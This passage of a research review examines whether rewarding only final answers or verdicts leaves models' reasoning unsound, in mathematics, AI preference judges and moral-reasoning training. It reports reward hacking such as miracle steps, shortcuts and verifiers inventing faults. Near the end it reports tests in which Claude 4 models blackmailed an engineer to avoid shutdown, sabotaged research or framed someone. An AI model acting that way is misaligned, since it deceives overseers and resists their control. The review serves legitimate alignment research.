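| One number changed in the middle | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Right answer replaced with the same wrong number throughout | 62% | 54% | 25% |

A changed number in the middle of a chain may sometimes be harmless, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps relied on it. The results in the last two rows are harder to excuse, because the larger judges accepted a wrong answer more often when the chain agreed with it, even though that version contained more errors. Such a judge would probably accept the careless chain about Dana, which agrees with its verdict.

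The audit does not affect the theorem or show that the trained model failed to improve. The judges did reject many more right-answer solutions from older models, including the family that Wen and colleagues used, than from newer ones. But if a judge overlooks planted errors, its acceptance of a chain is weak evidence that the chain is correct. The metric also adds little with newer models. The average gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones.

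Some of the reported gains in plain accuracy are doubtful too. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) retested published models under matched conditions. One model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%. When shown only the first 80% of each problem's text, another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correctly answered 58% of the problems in an older set but none from the 2025 AIME, which suggests that it had memorized the older ones. Tu and colleagues accept that rewarding answers works in mathematics and code, but they would treat claims of better reasoning as provisional until researchers control for such flaws in testing. They also point out that a model may not have reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote, even when that reasoning is correct.

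### When the model doesn't need its reasoning

Yu and colleagues tested that last possibility on 40 tasks, including geometry and matrix puzzles. Training a small model on final answers improved its accuracy. But on 19 of the tasks, the model's answer came to depend less on its chain of thought, and on 17, it became harder to work out the answer from the chain alone.

By the end of training, the chain had almost no effect on the answer in 18 tasks. The researchers suspected that the model could do many of these tasks without reasoning. So they trained it to answer directly, and it did about as well or better on the tasks where its chains had been both unimportant and insufficient. The model's reasoning improved reliably only on tasks where its accuracy rose by more than 50 points. A model that starts out guessing on a yes-or-no question can't improve by more than 50 points.

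Moral verdicts may well resemble the tasks on which the chain stopped affecting the answer, because a model can often give the expected verdict straight away. Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train the model on a small number of good worked examples first. The other was to add rewards for chains that affected the answer and were sufficient to reach it, which improved both qualities without reducing accuracy. But neither reward depends on whether the reasoning is true, so a model could earn both by stating a prejudice that determined its verdict.

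### Right answers with missing steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified six ways a model trained on final answers gets them right by unsound reasoning. One is coincidence, as when crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4. Another is testing a rule on a few numbers and declaring it true for all numbers. A third is the miracle step, in which the right answer appears after reasoning that does not lead to it.

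The researchers then made the model answer without any reasoning. Its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems on which it had used miracle steps, compared with 63% of those on which its solution had been unsound in other ways. They think the model had probably memorized some answers, though they did not prove this. On a yes-or-no question, a model can reach the right verdict without memorizing it, because there are only two possible answers.

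To fix this, Mang and colleagues replaced the reward for answers with a score for reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, and a smaller model learned to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% with answer rewards to 62.6% with rubric rewards. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but mistakes that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attributed that rise to the model writing out more of its reasoning.

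This is a large improvement, and the rubric-trained model also got more final answers right. But Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that the smaller model learned from, and judged the final results, which is one reason for caution. The researchers compared its judgments with human annotators' and found good agreement and no favoritism. Still, 17.6% of the solutions with the top rubric score were unsound. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the feedback more specific by having the judge match each rubric item to a particular step.

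More capable models take shortcuts too. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined right answers that recent models gave to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of these answers came from shortcuts such as guessing a formula or searching through numbers. Shortcuts were more common on harder problems and on those with short, easily checked answers.

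Some of these shortcuts are sound, though. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size, tried nearby primes and found six that worked. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so multiplying the six primes together proves the answer is right. Whether a method is legitimate depends partly on what the examiner wanted to see, and examiners may disagree about that even more in ethics.

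### Checking the checker

DeepSeek, which had decided against scoring steps when it trained R1, later trained a model to grade whole proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts give proofs 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatal ones. A verifier model then learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. Apart from a check on format, its reward was

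1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

This is close to verdict-only reward, with three possible verdicts instead of two. The team saw that the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. So it trained a second verifier to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. It then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second one's rating. The average rating of the first verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed just as accurate.

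Rewarding the reasons improved them without changing the verdicts, so rewarding scores alone had left room for improvement. The ratings came from the same second verifier used to train the first, so part of the rise may reflect the first learning to produce whatever the second rates highly. Even so, a model trained to write proofs for the verifier scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts checked its proofs.

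Other AI judges have done worse. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models grade university-level proofs, includes an algebra problem in which the statement to be proved is false. Some models "proved" it by inventing a mathematical property. Human graders gave those proofs 0, while nearly every leading AI judge gave them 0.9 or 1. If a judge of moral reasoning were given a mistaken verdict as the label, it might score bad arguments for that verdict just as highly.

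In mathematics, one way to avoid relying on such judges is to write proofs in a formal language. A program such as Lean then accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before by fixed rules. Lean now checks research-level proofs, including some that AI models wrote. A model rewarded for passing this check still gets a single yes or no, but a proof with an invalid step will not pass.

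*LogicGraph* (2026) describes a logic puzzle in which AI judges accepted a step that a formal checker rejected. A model concluded that something was "controlled" from two facts about it, but left out the rule connecting those facts to the conclusion. The judges apparently accepted the step because they filled in the rule themselves.

Moral arguments routinely leave out such rules. "Dana told no one, so she acted wrongly" needs a premise about when people must send a message. Once someone had written that premise down, a program could check the inference using a formal logic for reasons, such as the one Dargasz used. But it could not check whether the premise was true, or whether it allowed for every good excuse. Moral philosophers often disagree about such premises, whereas mathematicians can start from shared axioms.

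### What carries over to yes-or-no moral questions

The loophole in DeepSeek's first verifier would also exist in ethics, because a model rewarded only for its score or verdict can invent the reasons. And anyone who uses an AI judge to grade moral reasoning could test it as Taşaltı and colleagues did, by planting errors and seeing whether it notices. Three features of mathematics are harder to reproduce:

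- **A large answer space.** An AIME answer can be any of 1,000 numbers, so a random guess is almost always wrong, whereas on a yes-or-no question it is right half the time.

- **Agreed steps.** Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their step labels because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous, and those were grade-school problems. According to *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025), a program can often check the steps of tasks built from simple operations, but most tasks in ordinary language need human annotators. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, consider it an open question whether models trained on mathematical steps can find errors in fields such as medicine and law. In ethics, annotators might agree that Dana had a reason to stay home but not on how much it excuses.

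- **Certain labels.** Even mathematical answer keys contain mistakes. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), an automatic grader and an AI judge disagreed about 17.9% of answers in a set where answers take many forms, partly because some reference answers were defective, but about only 0.7% where answers were whole numbers. Still, the answers were reliable enough that Lightman and colleagues could mostly show their labelers solutions with wrong final answers, knowing that each contained a mistake. If a chain of thought forgives Dana and the label condemns her, the mistake may be in the label.

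## What verdict-only reward did to the reasons of AI preference judges

The closest measured analogue to rewarding moral verdicts is the training of AI models that judge other models' writing. Such a judge reads a request and two responses, writes a critique, and picks the better response. In training, it earns a reward if its pick matches the one people preferred. Developers then use the judge to train other models, so its mistakes can spread to them.

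Like the question about Dana, this task has only two possible answers and often involves values. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who froze during a presentation and feels terrible about it. One response sympathizes and offers a few suggestions. The other explains that anxiety involves the amygdala and tells the person to practice more. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response but gives as its reason that bullet points are easy to scan, and verdict-only reward would still give it full marks.

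### How often right picks have flawed reasons

Two teams at the Chinese company Alibaba studied this problem in early 2026. The first, Zongqi Wang and colleagues, used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained why they preferred one of two responses. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the main arguments in each AI judge's critique with those in the human critique. When the judge picked the right response, its critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% for a small judge with 7 billion parameters. On math problems, the same models almost never reached a right answer through invalid reasoning.

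Wrong picks nearly always had flawed critiques too. If we assume they always did, we can use these figures and each judge's accuracy to estimate that flawed critiques led to the right pick 45% to 58% of the time, depending on the judge, which is about chance.

The contrast with mathematics is probably somewhat exaggerated, because a mathematical solution can be valid even if it differs from the reference solution, whereas a critique counted as sound only if it shared enough of the human critique's arguments. The rates of flawed reasons also depend heavily on how researchers compare the reasons. Lai and colleagues used a different method on HelpSteer3 and found flawed reasons behind only 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks.

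These figures describe finished models, so they don't show what verdict-only reward did to them. To test that, Zongqi Wang and colleagues trained judges with and without a bonus for good critiques. A right pick earned 1 point, plus the bonus if the critique's F1 score against the human critique was above 0.5. The F1 score combines the share of the judge's arguments that matched human ones and the share of the human arguments that the judge found. A judge that made three arguments, one of which matched one of two human arguments, would score 0.4 and get no bonus. A wrong pick earned nothing, however good the critique. Most of the training data had no human critiques, so a second model learned to predict the bonus for those cases.

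Without the bonus, the 7-billion-parameter judge was less accurate on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports that the judge's average accuracy fell from 0.648 to 0.616, but the 0.648 excludes one benchmark. Averaged over all seven, accuracy fell from 0.634 to 0.616, or about 2 percentage points instead of 3.

The critiques changed more than the picks did. The judge trained only on picks used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for the judge that also got the bonus. The picks-only judge relied more on general praise such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", while the other judge more often used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated".

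### Reasons before and after training

The second Alibaba team, Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured a judge's reasons before and after training. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the share of the human reasons that the judge also gives. They calculated it in four steps:

1. An AI model splits the human explanation into separate reasons, dropping vague or repeated ones.
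2. The judge lists up to five reasons of its own, then makes its pick.
3. Another AI model scores how well the judge's reasons match each human reason, from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad remark can't count several times.
4. The scores are added up and divided by the number of human reasons, and the results are averaged over all cases.

One request was for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. People preferred the second response and made four points about the pair. The first response left out the product's name, used hashtags and went over the limit, while the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the second response, but o3 found three of the four points and scored 0.75, while o3-mini scored 0. o3-mini praised the second response for its emoji and its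 "Under 100 Characters" heading without checking the length of either response.

The team then trained judges with GRPO, using two different rewards. The verdict-only reward was 1 for a right pick and 0 for a wrong one. The combined reward was also 0 for a wrong pick, but for a right pick it depended on how many of the human reasons the judge gave and how high it listed them. For example, if a judge picked correctly and matched two of four human reasons, the combined reward would be about 0.42 if the matches were first and third on its list, but only about 0.16 if they were fourth and fifth. The verdict-only reward would be 1 in both cases.

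| | Before training | Verdict-only reward | Combined reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency on creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The combined reward was bound to do well on rationale consistency, since it rewarded something very similar. More importantly, verdict-only reward left the judges' reasons worse than they were before training. Rationale consistency fell by 16% on HelpSteer3 and by 30% on creative writing, which was not in the training data. Creative writing is probably more like ethics than code or science is, because a judge can less often decide by checking a fact.

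The judges rewarded only for their verdicts also gave worse verdicts on new questions. Across two other benchmarks, the model with 14 billion parameters averaged 76.8% with verdict-only reward and 82.9% with the combined reward. A larger model averaged 80.3% and 84.6%. On the safety questions, which are the closest to ethics, the combined reward made little difference. It raised the smaller model's score from 91.7% to 93.2% and left the larger one's at 93.6%.

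### Why the picks stayed level while the reasons got worse

During training, the two kinds of judge earned almost the same reward for their picks. But the judge trained only on picks gave steadily worse reasons, which ended up scoring about 24% lower than the other judge's.

Binghai Wang and colleagues argue that this happened because careful checking did little to improve the reward. A judge could often pick the right response either by counting the characters in an advertisement or by noticing that one response looked tidier, so training did little to preserve the checking. The judge came to cite less evidence and make more vague criticisms, such as saying that some code had a logical error without saying where, and more general remarks, such as "Response B is more detailed."

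This explains why nothing protected the careful reasons, but it doesn't fully explain why they declined. Before training, most of the judge's reasons cited evidence. Rad and colleagues' simplified version of GRPO predicts that if careful and careless reasons earn exactly the same reward, the more common kind will take over. So the careless reasons probably had some small advantage. Perhaps a judge whose first impression is right can only lose reward by looking for faults in the response it prefers, because it might switch to the wrong one. The team suspected something similar. One-sided praise had increased, which suggested that the judge often chose a winner first and then praised it.

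The weaker results on new benchmarks are what we would expect from the argument about broken promises. Judges with good reasons and judges with bad reasons earned about the same reward in training. The difference between them showed up on other questions, as did the difference between the harm rule and the release rule in Dev's case.

### Did the reasoning itself get worse?

Matching human reasons is an imperfect measure of sound reasoning, because a judge gets full credit for sharing the annotators' prejudices and none for finding a real fault they missed. Even the best of the 19 models that Binghai Wang and colleagues tested scored only about 0.4, but people might not score much higher against one another. In a study by Machidon and colleagues, annotators' reasons for calling everyday actions wrong overlapped by 0.42 on average, though on a different measure.

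The way the team prepared the human reasons may also have exaggerated the decline. For HelpSteer3, the team told the AI model to keep only criticisms, so a judge that switched from criticizing the worse response to praising the better one could lose points even if it noticed just as much. In one case, people criticized a response for leaving out a section on a game character's unique abilities. Before training, the judge said the other response included this section, which counted as a match. After verdict-only training, it said the other response included all the required sections, which counted as a miss. But rationale consistency fell even further on creative writing, where the human reasons included strengths as well as faults. The accuracy results don't depend on matching reasons.

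It is unclear whether the judges reasoned worse or only explained themselves worse. Zongqi Wang and colleagues graded only the critique at the end of a judge's chain of thought. A judge could compare two responses carefully and then write a poor critique, and verdict-only reward would not discourage this. The drop in accuracy on other benchmarks suggests that more than the critiques got worse. But neither team tested faithfulness by changing or removing the reasons to see whether the verdict changed.

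The evidence is also narrow. Both teams work at the same company and used AI models to match reasons, and the judges they trained had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the training questions were about general requests, code, mathematics or science. The main reasons to expect the same problem in ethics are the two-way format and how often a model can guess the expected verdict without careful thought.

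### What other teams found

Lai and colleagues, from the Chinese company StepFun and two universities, ran a similar experiment with a different reinforcement learning method. They measured the share of right picks whose reasons did not match a reference explanation:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Verdict-only reward | Reward only if pick and reasons both match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
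| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 24.6% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 45.2% | 47.4% | 34.9% |

Verdict-only reward clearly made the larger model, Qwen3-14B, give worse reasons, even though its picks became slightly more accurate on all three benchmarks. The smaller model's reasons barely changed. So the decline can happen outside Alibaba's experiments, but it doesn't always. Binghai Wang's team had also trained Qwen3-14B, so this is weaker evidence that other kinds of model would behave the same way.

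Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. For HelpSteer3 it combined several people's reviews, but for the other two benchmarks it was given only the right pick and had to infer the reasons. The results on those two benchmarks therefore measure how well the judges' reasons matched Gemini's. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a pick may have several valid reasons, but consider this a minor problem because strong models mostly agreed with the references.

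In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated both Alibaba methods and found almost no gain in accuracy over verdict-only reward. With one starting model, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 65.9% for verdict-only reward, 65.9% for Binghai Wang's method and 66.3% for Zongqi Wang's. With another, the figures were 67.4%, 66.6% and 67.2%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Binghai Wang's method, which could use only the 12,000 examples with human critiques, while the other two used all 60,000. But even with the full set, Zongqi Wang's method did about the same as verdict-only reward.

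Li and colleagues got better results from their own method, which gives a judge credit for covering specific points and making no mistakes about them. When they removed this credit, the reasons again got much worse while the picks hardly changed. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell from 77.7% to 76.7%, but the share of right picks with flawed critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. This was not quite verdict-only training, because the judge still received hints about missing points when all its attempts failed.

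The teams also disagree about how much this matters to the models that judges train. In Binghai Wang's experiment, a model trained by the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained by the verdict-only judge. Li and colleagues found differences of less than 1 point between verdict-only reward and either Alibaba method. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges were effective only if they had seen a stronger judge's reasoning during training, but the models these judges trained still learned to write responses that fooled AI judges.

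The clearest contrary result comes from a model that judges speech. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained it to compare two recordings and explain which was better. Reinforcement learning never directly rewarded the text of its explanations, but human listeners found that the explanations came to cite more specific sounds. The model had first learned to imitate written explanations, which may have helped, as worked examples did in Yu and colleagues' experiments. But more specific reasons are not always better, and Huo and colleagues found that persuasive explanations could still accompany wrong verdicts.

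## What training on moral questions has shown

The most direct test of verdict-only reward would be to train the same model twice on the same ethical questions, once rewarding only its verdicts and once also rewarding its reasons, but no one seems to have published one. Binghai Wang and colleagues made that comparison with AI judges, but mostly on questions that weren't moral. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) rewarded models for either moral actions or moral reasoning while they played a game about cooperation. At the largest model size, each kind of reward lowered accuracy on the ETHICS benchmark by about 11 points.

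The rest of the evidence comes from studies that used different models and tests, and often no reward. Several used fine-tuning, which here means training a model to copy good answers. A model that copies an answer doesn't have to work it out, so these studies are only indirect evidence about verdict-only reward.

### Verdicts alone

Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, fine-tuned a small, older model, Flan-T5-XL, on labels from the five parts of ETHICS. Its accuracy changed as follows:

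| Part of ETHICS | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% |
| Commonsense morality | 52.0% | 62.7% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| Deontology | 51.2% | 48.5% |

The strong utilitarian result probably reflects a shortcut. Each question in that part presents two situations, and the model must say which is more pleasant. The researchers found a positional bias in the labels, meaning that a situation's position helped to predict the answer. If the more pleasant situation came first in 95 pairs out of 100, a model could score 95% by always choosing the first.

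The virtue ethics part of ETHICS may also allow a shortcut. It pairs each scenario with five character traits, only one of which fits, so a model that always answered "no" would score 80%. The remaining results are a gain of 11 points on commonsense morality, a small gain on justice and a small loss on deontology. A stronger model would surely do better, but it could use the same shortcuts.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, argue that the problem extends beyond a few badly built datasets. They trained BERT, another small model, to identify which basic moral concern a situation involves, such as fairness or respect for authority. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both have the label for defying authority, though the sentences have almost nothing in common. Liu and colleagues think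 a language model groups situations by how similar their descriptions are, so it will classify a new case correctly only if it has trained on a similar one.

In one test, researchers simplified the labels to two options and increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000. Accuracy on unseen cases did not improve on one dataset and barely improved on another. When the same model learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, its accuracy on unseen reviews kept rising toward 100%.

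In some of Liu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training cases approached 100%, which they take as a sign that the task was not too hard. But a model can memorize arbitrary labels. If annotators often disagree about which concern a situation involves, as Machidon and colleagues' annotators did, no amount of data will make the labels predictable. So the result may be due as much to the labels as to the model. It is also about identifying kinds of moral concern, which are closer to reasons than to verdicts.

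### Verdicts with reasons added

The same paper comes close to making the missing comparison. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a larger model, to judge situations in four ways. In one situation, a coworker had crashed into the narrator's car, and the question was whether to remind the coworker to pay for the repairs. They trained the model either to write only the judgment ("You should") or to first write the moral concern (fairness), a rule of thumb (people who crash into someone's car should pay for the repairs), or both.

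| What the model learned to write | Score on SocialChem | Score on MIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgment only | 0.230 | 0.071 |
| Concern, then judgment | 0.464 | 0.314 |
| Rule of thumb, then judgment | 0.464 | 0.061 |
| Concern, rule of thumb, then judgment | 0.463 | 0.306 |

Naming the concern first helped on both datasets, but stating a rule first helped on only one, although a rule is much more like a reason than a concern is. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rules, which are far longer than the judgments, made the training harder.

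These scores measure how many words the model's judgment shares with the reference judgment, which is a poor way to grade verdicts. By the usual formula, "You should not" would score 0.8 out of 1 against "You should". The table offers some support for teaching reasons along with verdicts, but it can't show how many more verdicts were right.

An and Du used reinforcement learning to reward choices that a target theory favored, with a bonus for using words associated with that theory. To get the labels, they had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through the 680 high-ambiguity dilemmas in MoralChoice as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and recorded its choices. This avoids the objection that hard dilemmas have no single right answer, because each label records only what a theory recommends, as judged by Claude.

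The theories disagreed on 171 of the dilemmas. An and Du trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 119 of these and tested it on 50 others, with no mention of any theory in the test prompt. They did this separately for each theory:

| Target theory | Alignment score before | Best score during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 (no improvement) |

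The gains of 0.757 and 0.450 are not gains in accuracy. Let s be the share of cases in which the model picks the action that a theory favors. The alignment score for that theory is

e^(s/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over all three theories)

where τ is a setting that controls how much the formula exaggerates differences. Suppose τ is 0.2. A model that agrees with virtue ethics in 60% of cases and with each of the other theories in 40% would score 0.58 for virtue ethics and 0.21 for each of the others, much like the model before training. If it then came to agree with utilitarianism in 80% of cases and with the others in 20%, its utilitarian score would be 0.91. Under those assumptions, a 40-point gain in agreement would look like a 70-point gain.

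An and Du also reported each model's best score during training, measured on the test cases. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse, so a developer who could not see the test results might have ended up with a weaker model.

The order of the options may also matter here. Claude's utilitarian answer was the first option in 58.5% of the 680 cases, and its deontological answer was the first option in 74.7%. That difference of about 110 cases must come from the 171 where the theories disagree, so in at least 64% of those, utilitarianism favored the second option and deontology the first. In the paper's examples, the first option is also the more restrained one, such as refusing to kill a wounded enemy or refusing to assist in a suicide. A model could therefore have moved toward either theory without weighing consequences or duties, by learning to prefer one position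 or to prefer action or restraint.

The paper reports no experiment without the word bonus, so nobody can tell what the bonus contributed. An and Du point out that it could never make a wrong choice score higher than a right one. A wrong choice scored at most 1 point (−1 + 2), while a right one scored at least 3. But the bonus could still have a large effect when all four answers in a group made the right choice. A reward based only on verdicts would teach the model nothing from that group. With the bonus, if three answers used one listed word and the fourth used two, the GRPO formula would give the fourth an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone right verdict gets in a group of four when nothing else differs. Once a model gets most verdicts right, a reward like this mainly teaches it to use the listed words.

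### Reasons alone

Zhang and colleagues left the verdict out of the reward. They trained models on *MoReBench* and used the rubric score as the reward. Their best method, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.37 to 0.67, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 0.54. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and an answer that met 70% of the good criteria by weight and 3% of the bad ones would score 0.67.

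Using GPT-5 to grade every answer during training would have cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate its marks. This small judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of marks for the main set of cases and 69% for cases that ask a model to reason within a given theory. The second figure is fairly low, since each mark is a yes or a no. Yet scores on the theory cases rose from 0.45 to 0.76, about as much as scores on the main set.

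The same small judge seems to have supplied both the rewards and the final scores. If so, the gain combines better coverage of what the experts wanted with writing in ways that this judge scores highly, and the score can't separate the two. Having GPT-5 or human experts grade the final answers would help. Even a perfect judge's scores would show only that the answers mentioned and connected more considerations, because the rubrics accept more than one conclusion. Zhu and Lazar found that a small model scores close to the best ones under looser criteria, which suggests that some of the room for improvement was in matching the experts' particular points.

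Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues also tried rewarding reasons, with much worse results. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare pairs of justifications and pick the one that was more persuasive and truer to the relevant theory. They trained a small reward model on these preferences and used it to score the justifications that Flan-T5-XL wrote. In another version, an existing language model scored them directly. In both versions, accuracy on every part of ETHICS ended within 2 points of its level before any training.

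The researchers blame a mismatch between the reward models and Flan-T5-XL. The reward models gave low scores even to good justifications, and Flan-T5-XL could not write anything they would score highly, so it may have learned to give bland answers instead. The reward itself was also doubtful, because the preferred justification in the test pairs always came from Gemini and the other from an older model, Llama 2. A reward model could therefore have learned to recognize which model wrote each justification. For justice, the reward model preferred the Llama 2 justification 94% of the time, the opposite of what its training was supposed to teach. The researchers count this as a success because those justifications were more detailed. The experiment's failure is weak evidence against rewarding reasons in general, but it shows how badly such a reward can go wrong.

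De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues built a more careful version. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfill both duties in any of them, so the model could not avoid the choice by suggesting a compromise. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned theory, then compared every pair of arguments twice, once in each order. No verdict counted as correct, and the reward depended on how often an argument won these comparisons.

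After training, the model's verdicts on ambiguous MoralChoice cases were less likely to flip when the researchers swapped the options (6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%). Other measures of its judgment did not improve:

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Siding with whoever tells the story, even when the other person tells it | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting a questionable assumption in the user's account | 5.2% | 7.5% |
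| Choosing the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for decisive arguments takes the easiest premise, the one in the question. If a user wrote that Dana had selfishly skipped her shift, the model could build a firm argument on the premise that she was selfish. A judge that compares only the quality of two arguments cannot penalize a false premise they share.

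The researchers used one small model, which judged its own work, and trained each version only once. Its judging also became less consistent. On a separate set of arguments written by people, swapping the order of a pair changed its preference 30% of the time before training and 39% afterward. A stronger, independent judge might have selected for better judgment.

Rewarding only the reasons can also disconnect them from the verdict. When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded their AI judges only for matching human reasons, the judges began to make choices that contradicted their stated reasons. Such a reward doesn't depend on whether the verdict follows from the reasons.

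### Teaching reasons by example

The most encouraging results for teaching models reasons come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples to see which would stop this behavior.

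The researchers began with about 10,000 cases like the tests, in which an AI had a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept only transcripts in which the AI behaved well. Next, they generated transcripts with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The AI behaved well in these transcripts too, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. In a third dataset, the user faced a difficult situation instead of the AI. The user asked for advice, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why.

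| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Bad behavior on the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 22% |
| Good behavior in cases like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behavior with ethical reasoning in such cases | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows matter most because the conduct was acceptable in both. Showing the model what to do removed about a third of the bad behavior, and also showing it the reasons removed most of it.

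Training on the advice examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about cases like the tests. It also carried over better, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misconduct. Training on cases like the tests reduced bad behavior on the tests but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

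In the last step of preparing those examples, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the rate of bad behavior was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so asking for advice did little by itself.

It's less clear that the reasons made the difference. The extra instructions also told the AI to be honest, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people, so the transcripts may have shown better values as well as more reasoning. Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution can also change both the advice and the explanation. A cleaner experiment would hold the conduct and values fixed and vary only how fully the AI explained itself.

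Another possible explanation is that the first dataset was unusually weak. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that filtering bad conduct out of a model's training examples often has surprisingly little effect. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, having a different model write the answers to certain prompts could remove a tendency to blackmail, but dropping those prompts did not. Examples that looked fine apparently still passed on something from the model that wrote them. If that happened at Anthropic too, the 15% reflects a problem with copying a flawed model, and a reward for good conduct might have worked better.

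The Anthropic study differs from verdict-only reward in other ways. Most of its experiments used fine-tuning, though Kutasov and colleagues say reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects. By "reasoning" they mean the explanation the model gives the user, since they turned off its private chain of thought. Almost everyone agrees that an AI should not blackmail an engineer, so the tests measure whether a model acts on a clear verdict more than whether it can reach a difficult one.

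Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of reasons more cleanly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained one copy of a model on documents explaining that certain cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, came from valuing affordable things, and another copy on documents explaining that they came from valuing American things. They then trained both copies on the same cheese preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese preferences fit both values, just as the three broken promises fit both the harm rule and the release rule, and the stated reasons determined which value each copy applied to new cases.

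Li and colleagues then used the method on tests like Anthropic's. They had models read documents explaining a set of principles, then fine-tuned the models on examples of good conduct. In one model, this cut bad behavior from 68% to 5%, while fine-tuning on examples that included a chain of thought cut it to 48%. In another, the method cut bad behavior from 54% to 7%, while fine-tuning with a chain of thought cut it to 14%. With enough examples, though, fine-tuning with a chain of thought did as well in the second model.

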